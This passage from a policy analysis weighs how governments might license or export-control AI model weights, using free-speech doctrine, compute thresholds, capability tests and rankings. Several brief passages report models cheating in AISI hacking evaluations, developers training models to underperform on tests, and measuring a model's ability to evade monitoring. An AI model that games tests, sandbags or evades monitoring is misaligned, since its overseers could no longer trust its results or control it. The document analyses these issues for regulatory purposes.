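| Weights are not speech | Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a reasonable link between it and the rule |
| Weights are partly speech, but the rule targets what they do | Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary |
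| Weights are speech, and the rule targets their content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it |

The wording of a rule can change which row it falls in. A limit on training compute doesn't depend on what a model might tell its users. A rule against models that can explain how to make a pathogen does depend on the content of their answers, so an opponent could call it content-based. The government would reply, as Lawfare's essay on the California bill does, that the rule restricts weights because of what they enable people to do. That reply is easier to make about a model that breaks into computers by itself.

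The availability of foreign models matters under intermediate scrutiny because, according to the Sixth Circuit, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. If Alibaba has already published a model with the same dangerous capability, a US developer can argue that blocking its own release would not reduce the harm. This argument would not always succeed, since courts upheld the order against DeCSS even though the program was widely available online.

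The government can also try to justify a prior restraint by pointing to an emergency. The Ninth Circuit explained that it would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. That wording comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government could seldom meet this standard for weights, because the damage depends on what someone unknown later does with them. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

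### Building safeguards into a license

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems prudent, because if the system lacks those protections and a court decides that weights are speech, the court may strike the system down just when officials need it.

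The standard model for such protections is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so, and a court convicted him even though the state admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It allowed states to require submission in advance, but only with these safeguards:

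- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a license or go to court to stop the showing.
- Any ban before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest period that still allows a sound decision.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's system had none of these. In the only reported case showing how long an appeal took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a film ordinance under which officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court.

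Suppose BIS has ended the exemption for published weights. On March 1 it orders a US developer not to post a model that day, because government testers found that it can write working attacks on hospital software. Under the ordinary export procedure, the developer applies for a license and may wait until May 30, when the 90-day limit expires. BIS can then refer the case to the president, who has no deadline. The 2018 export control statute also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, though the developer could still bring a constitutional claim. The Ninth Circuit found largely the same defects in 1999.

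A version with *Freedman*'s safeguards might give BIS until March 15 to lift the order or go to court. A judge would hold a hearing by March 25 and rule by April 1. BIS would have to present its test results and show that the danger came from the weights themselves and that people couldn't already get the same help from a public model. If BIS failed, the developer could publish after a 31-day delay, unless an appeals court intervened.

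The judge would have good reason to keep the order in force during those weeks, because nobody can recall weights after their release. The delay need not burden the developer much. The Supreme Court suggested in *Freedman* that exhibitors could submit films well before opening night, and a developer could submit a finished model a month before its planned release. The evidence would be a harder problem, because a judge would have a few weeks to assess a technical dispute about what a model can do, perhaps in a closed hearing, since a public demonstration of the attacks would help attackers.

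An order like the one Anthropic received in June would fail this test if used to stop an open release. That order had no expiry date, gave no reasons, and left the company to persuade the officials who had issued it.

A license based on training compute might not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In a 2002 case about permits for rallies in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system does not need *Freedman*'s deadlines or its burden of proof if it applies regardless of the content of speech. Such a system still needs standards clear enough for a court to review the official's decision.

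The current US system for reviewing frontier models would have trouble meeting even that requirement if officials extended the system to publication. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had not released the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. A judge can't easily tell whether officials followed their own standards if the developer has never seen those standards.

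## Can training compute define the cut-off for frontier models?

Developers can follow a licensing rule, and judges can review it, only if it states which models it covers. Since 2023, US officials and legislators have mostly defined the cut-off by training compute, usually 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

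### Why regulators chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. It can't predict as precisely what the finished model will be able to do. Under a compute limit, a company can therefore tell early whether it will need a license. Measuring compute also takes little work, since the calculation needs only a few numbers from the developer's records, while a serious test of a model's hacking or laboratory skills can occupy experts for weeks.

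Officials can check a developer's reported compute against the hardware it used. Suppose a developer reports 9×10^25 operations, and its cloud bills show that it used 25,000 H100s for 120 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips averaged 35 percent of that, they performed 9.1×10^25 operations, close to the reported figure. If they averaged 40 percent, they performed 1.04×10^26, and the model is over the limit. Officials could use this check to catch a developer that reported half its true compute, but they would need detailed logs to settle a close case.

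*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute has properties no other AI input shares and is a good target for governments that want to regulate inputs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues more modestly that the main reason to use compute thresholds is that they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

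A weight control defined by a compute limit depends on records of how chips were used, not on export controls on the chips. A developer can add up the operations whether it used Nvidia, Google or Huawei hardware, though a government that already tracks large clusters can more easily spot a false total.

### How 10^26 spread

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy. Developers who used more than that to train a model had to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster at that limit, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could train a model at the 10^26 limit in 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the limit was 10^23 operations, which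 is above the 6×10^22 used to train the biological model described earlier.

No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2×10^25, so the order targeted models that developers had not yet built.

The order only required reports, but in January 2025 BIS made the same number the trigger for a license in entry 4E091. President Trump revoked the order a week later, but by then the number was in wider use. California legislators had put it in SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and they used it again in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. China's October 2026 draft also uses it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, notes that US bills often use a high training threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower one, presuming that a general-purpose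 model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

No one has shown that models change in any particular way at 10^26 training operations, and the threshold seems to have lasted largely because it was already familiar.

### Counting operations and counting parameters

The usual rule of thumb for training compute (C) is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

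A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. If one with 400 billion parameters is trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training compute is 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13), or 9.6×10^25 operations, just under the cut-off. Training it on 5 percent more tokens raises the total to 1.008×10^26, which is over the cut-off, but no user would notice the difference. A developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 41 trillion tokens and lose almost no capability.

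A model with slightly more than 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes 1.2×10^25 operations to train on the same 40 trillion tokens. It exceeds the parameter limit in China's draft but falls far short of the compute limit. It would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

A court or a website that hosts models could apply a parameter test without the developer's help. But parameter count is a poor measure of ability, and parameters are easy to remove. The developer of a model with 2.05 trillion parameters could delete the least-used 3 percent and get below the limit, possibly with little loss of quality. A dense model with 1.9 trillion parameters would also fall below the limit, although training it on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.6×10^26 operations. If Z.AI is right that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times as large,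 parameter count is also becoming less informative.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

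backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the low figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the thread, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, used more. So a limit of 10^26 might have covered the best Claude models, but it would have missed others that were at the frontier when they came out. If BIS had been enforcing 4E091, Anthropic could have sent those other models' weights to most of the world without a license.

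Nesov had also guessed that the Opus 4 models, an earlier Claude series, each took about 3×10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the assumptions behind that guess to a smaller model, less data per parameter, and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. The change in arithmetic alone can halve an estimate based on chips, and US officials could easily make errors of this size when judging whether a laboratory in Hangzhou had passed the cut-off.

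*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, reports that McCandlish said a regulatory limit of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. McCandlish also said that reliance on this limit had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that website in July, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

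McCandlish expects the lower limit to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Outsiders can't check this belief, since the other laboratories keep their figures secret, and a company that sells shares benefits from a reputation for efficiency. The compute figures are more credible, because a developer trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to publish evidence that the existing limit exempts most of its products.

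### What two years do to a fixed line

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer can reach the same level of ability a year later with about a sixth of the compute, and after t years the compute required falls from C to C/6^t.

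| Date | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| January 2026 | 1.7×10^25 | about 17,000 |
| January 2027 | 2.8×10^24 | about 2,800 |

Two years after BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer could build a model as capable as the models BIS had in mind with less than 3 percent of that compute. Limits on chips also become less effective as training needs less compute. A Chinese company that complied with the November 2026 rule, with about 760 H100s at one data center, could perform 2.8×10^24 operations in three and a half months.

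The sixfold figure is uncertain. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute required after two years would be 1.1×10^25, and if it improved tenfold, 10^24. Ho and colleagues concede that no single number captures everything a model can do, and they find signs that companies specialize in different skills. If developers train their models with the benchmarks in mind, measured efficiency rises faster than real usefulness.

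Small groups may not get the full benefit either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says that many improvements help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Some improvements are also trade secrets. A fixed limit therefore probably becomes less effective more slowly against a criminal group than against a well-funded laboratory. But a run of 2.8×10^24 operations is still large, so a laboratory working at that scale should get most of the gain. Even the threefold estimate leaves the limit nine times too high after two years.

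Whether a compute limit is "too high" depends on its purpose. To keep one dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to lower the limit every year, because the ability takes less and less compute to produce. To restrict only the most advanced models, it would have to keep the limit near the frontier, which may mean raising it as clusters grow. BIS took the second approach in 2025 by letting its limit rise with the best open model, but its rule would not cover a closed model with new abilities if unusually efficient training kept it under the limit.

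### What belongs in the total

How compute is counted can decide whether a model near the limit qualifies as a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, each token of the model's attempts takes about two operations per active parameter to generate and six to learn from. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model adds reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens. The model's total compute is 9.96×10^25 operations if only the learning is added, which is under the limit, but 1.008×10^26 if generation is included too. Developers also discard many attempts, which use compute for generation but not for learning. *California SB 53* (2025) includes reinforcement learning in its total, but a developer could still argue that discarded attempts were not part of the training.

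Text written by other models raises a different problem. The one-tenth test in the 2025 rule could add a closed model's training compute to the total for a model trained on its text. Without such a test, distilled models would escape the cut-off almost entirely, since the distillation run described earlier took only 6×10^20 operations. But the test also makes the count jump sharply at 10 percent. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 1.2×10^23 operations. If 9 percent of the text comes from a closed model that took 2×10^26, the count stays at 1.2×10^23. At 11 percent it rises to more than 2×10^26, and a model small enough to run on a laptop counts as a frontier model.

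Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it rarely changes the total much. A company could fine-tune a model of 8×10^25 operations on virus research, give it a dangerous new skill, and stay well below the limit of 10^26. Larger additions can accumulate without anyone knowing the total. If one company trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, a second adds 2×10^25 and a third adds 1.5×10^25, the third has a model above the limit and may not know it.

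*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the vetoed California bill, had a separate test for fine-tuning. From 2027, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have needed its own review if the fine-tuning exceeded an amount of compute set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million at market prices. At the November 2026 price of a B300 chip, $10 million buys about 4.5×10^24 operations. A dollar limit allows more compute as computing gets cheaper, without legislators having to amend it, but it doesn't account for better algorithms.

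Compute spent after training is the hardest to include. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it if its user lets it work longer on each problem. The gains level off, however, and the essay expresses doubt that a model at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount of compute.

Adding inference compute to the training total would not help, because the total would then mostly measure how popular the model was. An agent that uses the model with 50 billion active parameters to write 100 million tokens on one difficult problem performs 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what training took. A public service running the same model and producing 10 million tokens a second would match the whole training run in about four and a half months.

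The essay suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for some other systems. An export official would still have to decide on a license before the buyer had run the model. What the buyer could later do with the weights would depend partly on how many chips it had, so chip controls address this problem more directly than changing how training compute is counted.

### A first filter or the test for a license?

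Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the standard case for using compute as a first filter. They called it the best available tool for identifying potentially risky models and directing regulators' attention to them. They thought capability tests should then supplement it, and that arguing about which was better was misguided. Sara Hooker took the opposite view that year, calling fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

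Events since then support Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds, and Anthropic's models are a good example of what Hooker warned about. The same events are weaker evidence against using compute as a filter. Regulators can still use it to exclude the thousands of general-purpose models that are far too small to matter, as long as they set the threshold low and handle biological models separately.

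A license requirement can't set its compute threshold as low as a law that uses compute as a filter. A developer wrongly caught by a filter has to write a report or submit to a test. Under 4E091, the developer could have lost a sale, because BIS would have reviewed many applications with a presumption of denial. A rough measure is therefore more acceptable in SB 53, which mainly requires transparency, than in an export ban.

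A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations and 81 will have exceeded 10^26, with more added each year than the year before. If one team needed two weeks to test a model, testing 165 would take it more than six years. A government agency could manage that with several teams. Requiring export licenses for all models above 10^25 would be much harder to defend, since many of them would be well behind the frontier and have open equivalents.

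If outside estimates generally overstate training compute as much as Kaplan says they do for Claude, fewer models will cross either threshold than the April 2025 forecast suggests. That would ease the burden on regulators, but the thresholds would miss more models that are efficient and highly capable.

An export rule needs a cut-off, because requiring a license for every set of weights would cover student projects and spam filters. Some other duties do not need one. For example, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced that California's government had recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

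### Revising the number

Heim and Koessler considered "effective compute" a highly promising alternative. It multiplies the operations in a training run by the efficiency of the methods. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations, using methods twice as efficient as a reference design, counts as 10^26. The developer would have to supply the multiplier, but it treats its methods as secrets. Small test runs could provide an estimate, but Davidson's point about scale means that they could seriously understate the advantage in a full-sized run. Kaplan discusses how well a model predicts text as a measure that avoids the multiplier. That measure belongs with tests of the finished model.

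A regulator could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The threshold would rise with the frontier, and the number of current models above it should stay fairly stable. But a developer's obligations would depend on a competitor's confidential compute figure, and a capable model trained efficiently could still fall below the threshold.

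Someone also needs the authority to change the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027. Legislators removed a power to adjust SB 53's definitions before the bill passed, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and leaves those risks to future legislation.

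BIS is better placed because it can amend its regulations without a new statute, but it took 18 months to formally remove 4E091 after announcing that it would. At a rate of sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about fifteenfold in 18 months.

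## Can capability tests or rankings define the cut-off instead?

A government could define a frontier model by what it can do once trained, instead of by its training compute. It could require a license for models that pass a test of some dangerous ability, for models near the top of a ranking, or for closed models that outperform the best open-weight one. Any of these rules could cover an efficient model that a limit of 10^26 operations misses. But developers couldn't be sure before training whether their model would need a license, as they can with a compute limit.

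| Cut-off | Who measures | When the result is known | How a developer could influence it | Can an exporter know in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark on a test of dangerous ability | Government testers or approved firms | Days or weeks after training | Give testers a weaker version or poor tools | Partly, by running similar tests during training |
| Place in a ranking | Whoever runs the ranking | After release, and again after each rival's release | Skip benchmarks or time the release | No, because it depends on rivals' plans |
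| Better than the best open model | Whoever compares the two | After training, and again after each open release | Publish a strong open model | Only until someone publishes a better one |

### The UK institute's hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI worked on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that it took five months to design, build and secure.

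| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

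The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A real company's security staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, so the results are better evidence of the models' ability to break in than of their ability to avoid being caught.

If BIS required a license for the weights of any model that solves Zero Energy in at least half of its runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would clearly need one. It succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above 78 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ten runs would be too few to classify a model closer to the cut-off. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs on the easier range, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

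A pass mark of this kind stays useful longer than a compute limit because a model that can break into a well-secured network is dangerous however little compute it took to train. The control still loses its purpose once an open model can do the same. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. If the lag of six to seven months holds, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra in the spring of 2027. However, AISI has warned that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in 2026.

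### How the test conditions change the result

Testing without safeguards suits a control on weights better than one on API access, where the developer's filters stay in place. The same model could therefore be above the cut-off when its weights are exported but below it when it is offered through an API. A rule would have to specify which of the two it covers. The June order on Anthropic's models did not make this distinction.

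Test results also depend on the budget for each run. If AISI had stopped every run at $200, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have failed, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have solved the range more often than not. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limit on computation during a test changes a model's measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. An export rule would need to fix a budget, but a fixed sum buys more computation every year as prices fall.

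Tests can also disagree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reports results on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none at the top level, called Elite. The model would fall under a rule based on AISI's hardest range but not under one based on Irregular's top level. It also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's levels may not measure difficulty very consistently.

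Developers have set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI initially said of Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard for a company deciding how much security it needs. If export licensing used the same standard, developers would have to prove that a model lacks an ability, which is hard when better tools might bring the ability out.

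Tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons take longer because they often involve human participants. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes having novices work through a simulated sequence of laboratory steps, one group with a model and one without, and comparing their success rates. A study needs about 60 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 percent, and a developer with a launch date can't easily wait for the results.

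### Tests that developers want to fail

Companies normally want high scores because they help sell models. A license requirement would give them a reason to want low scores, at least in the tests that officials use. A developer could give testers an early version of the model, withhold the software tools that make it effective, or train it to do badly on tasks that look like hacking tests. AISI has tried ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, which suggests that it isn't easy to spot.

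Tests can also overstate a model's skill when the model cheats. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers have to read the records of individual runs to tell a real break-in from a trick that works only in the test.

A developer may exceed the cut-off unintentionally, even if it avoids teaching its model to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly emerge from general improvements in programming and autonomy. The developer can reduce the surprise by testing partly trained versions, though a late stage of training may still add a lot of capability.

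Forecasts of when models will pass a given mark have been poor. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. A new model would reach a cut-off set at four times the best model's current horizon in 16 months at the slower rate, and in just over nine months at the faster one. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, argued in a 2025 request for research proposals that capability tests were not on track for the role governments and companies had planned for them.

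### A place in a ranking

China's draft would restrict models that perform among the world's top ten, but it doesn't name a ranking. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to estimate how far open models lag in general ability. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held the first eight places, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ninth with 157.3 points. Kimi K3 was the only Chinese model in the top ten, so Moonshot would be the only Chinese company that needed a license. If the ranking counted only each company's best model, the top ten would also include models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and four Chinese companies would need licenses.

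The scores are too close to justify a cut-off at tenth place. Less than one point separated tenth from fifteenth. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was twelfth with 156.4, but its 90 percent range ran from 154.6 to 158.3, so its true score might have been higher than Kimi K3's.

A model's rank can also change when the model doesn't. Two stronger releases would have pushed Kimi K3 to eleventh, and OpenAI and Anthropic released at least two by November. Moonshot could have needed a license in September but not in November for the same weights, which would have been just as useful to whoever received them. If the ranking excluded models that are no longer available, every model below Fable 5 would have moved up a place when Anthropic switched it off in June.

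Rankings usually include only models that outsiders can test. If a company kept its best model internal and sold a copy of the weights privately, the model would never appear. Officials could rank models from confidential submissions, but then no developer could check its own position. Rankings seem more useful for choosing which models to examine than for deciding who needs a license.

### Better than the best open model

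The 2025 US rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, but it compared them by training compute. A government could compare test scores instead. If the best closed model scores C, the best open model scores O, and open models gain r points a year, the closed model stays under control for (C − O)/r years, until an open model matches its score.

In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, and the best open model, Kimi K3, scored 157.3. The controlled band between them was about 5 points wide. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so it rises by that much in a little over four months.

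By November the band had probably widened. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot had just released a stronger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and finds that K3.1 Pro matches the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached around September 1. Epoch AI's trend line was at about 165 on that date, which is a reasonable guess for K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch AI's scale. The band would then be 9 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

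Raschka's figure for the lag on December 3 is only 93 days. The two figures differ because closed models gained those 9 points in about ten weeks. If open models improve at the usual 14 points a year, Fable 5.2 would need a license until mid-2027. If they improve as quickly as the closed models did, one could catch up in January. An exporter could look up today's cut-off on a public website but could not tell a customer how long the license requirement would last.

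A single release can move the cut-off a long way. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3, the best open score was 152.0, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 would have raised the cut-off by more than 5 points and ended controls on 16 closed US models at once. Beijing could prolong controls on US companies by refusing to let Chinese developers publish their models. A US developer could end controls on its older closed models by publishing an open model that is about as good.

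The government could count only open models from its own country, so that foreign developers would not decide where the cut-off falls. On Raschka's index, the best US open model on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. Under this rule, US companies would need licenses for closed models that foreign customers could already replace with a free Chinese model.

A general index is also a poor measure of any one danger. In July, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on hacking. A rule based on index scores could therefore exempt a closed model from controls even if no open model yet matched it at breaking into networks. Comparing scores on tests of hacking or biology would fix this but require more testing.

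### How exact is an index score?

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide, explains that the index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The theory assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the benchmark's difficulty, d. The expected result is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − d))), where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Statisticians choose the values of θ, d and a that best fit all the known results. This lets them score a model that has taken only some of the benchmarks, but the score then depends on which ones it took.

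Anthropic calculates its own version, partly from internal benchmarks. It gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 149, while Epoch AI gives it 147.1. A cut-off at 148 would therefore cover o3 on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch AI's. The difference is about seven weeks of progress, which may not matter to a researcher, but an exporter could face criminal penalties depending on which score applied.

The speed of progress is uncertain too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic estimated how much its models' rate of improvement changed around the release of Mythos Preview. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. A regulator that wanted to raise its cut-off on a fixed schedule would have little basis for choosing the schedule.

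### What Kaplan would measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which is available earlier than any of these measures. Pretraining loss shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

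Pachocki wanted to pace development, not control exports, but the measure also has an advantage for exporters because a developer knows the loss before the model is finished and can often predict it from smaller runs. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, a difference of more than a year's progress. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

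A developer could also, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. And a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

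Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Overall capability and the effect on research look the most useful for an export rule. A foreign laboratory could use a model that speeds up research to build the next one, and a test of hacking alone would not detect that ability. But the best evidence on research speed comes from inside the developer's company. The ability to evade monitoring is better evidence of whether the developer can control the model than of what a foreign buyer would do with it.

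### Legal forms for a capability trigger

US officials could act on test results through a voluntary process, a temporary entry on the control list, or letters to single companies.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 created the voluntary process, which Mayer Brown describes as a way for developers and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. Later that month, a developer other than Anthropic said it had shown officials its new models and, at their request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. A bad test result under the voluntary process doesn't create a license requirement, and a developer can decline to take part. The process works mainly because BIS can respond to a refusal with a letter.

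A temporary entry under ECCN 0Y521, the control list's holding category, would bind every developer. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so weights, as technology, would fall under 0E521. A listing normally lasts one year unless BIS extends it, and it requires a license for exports to every country except Canada. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. BIS described the software by its function, which is a precedent for an AI control that doesn't mention compute.

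The one-year limit suits a capability that open models may match within months, because the control ends unless officials renew it. But the entry would be difficult to draft. BIS could write that the entry covers the weights of any model that solves a designated test in half of its runs, with safeguards off and up to $500 of computation per run. Developers could train their models to fail a published test, but if BIS kept the test secret, they could not classify their own models and would have to ask BIS each time.

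Letters avoid the drafting problem because they name the model, as the June order on Anthropic did. But other developers learn nothing about where the cut-off lies, and the company that receives the letter has no published standard to argue from. It might make sense to send a letter when a test reveals an urgent danger, then replace it within a few months with a 0Y521 listing that applies to everyone.

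### Using compute to choose what to test

Compute can also serve as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed. Officials would test every model above a low compute threshold, and whether a model needed a license would depend only on the results. A developer would know before training that its model would be tested, but not the result.

Suppose companies release 100 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 30 models, including nine of the dangerous ones. A license requirement based on compute alone would control those nine along with 21 harmless models. If capability tests on the 30 models flag 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the harmless ones, officials would control about eight dangerous models and one harmless one. Adding the tests would exempt about 20 harmless models from licensing but leave about one more dangerous model uncontrolled.

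Models that the threshold misses are the harder problem, because officials never look at them. Kaplan disclosed that many Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, which makes such misses more likely. backslashN worries that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Officials could lower the threshold and also test any model that scores within ten points of the leader on a public index. In Epoch AI's September data, about 30 models released over nine months met that condition, so testers would have had to handle three or four a month.

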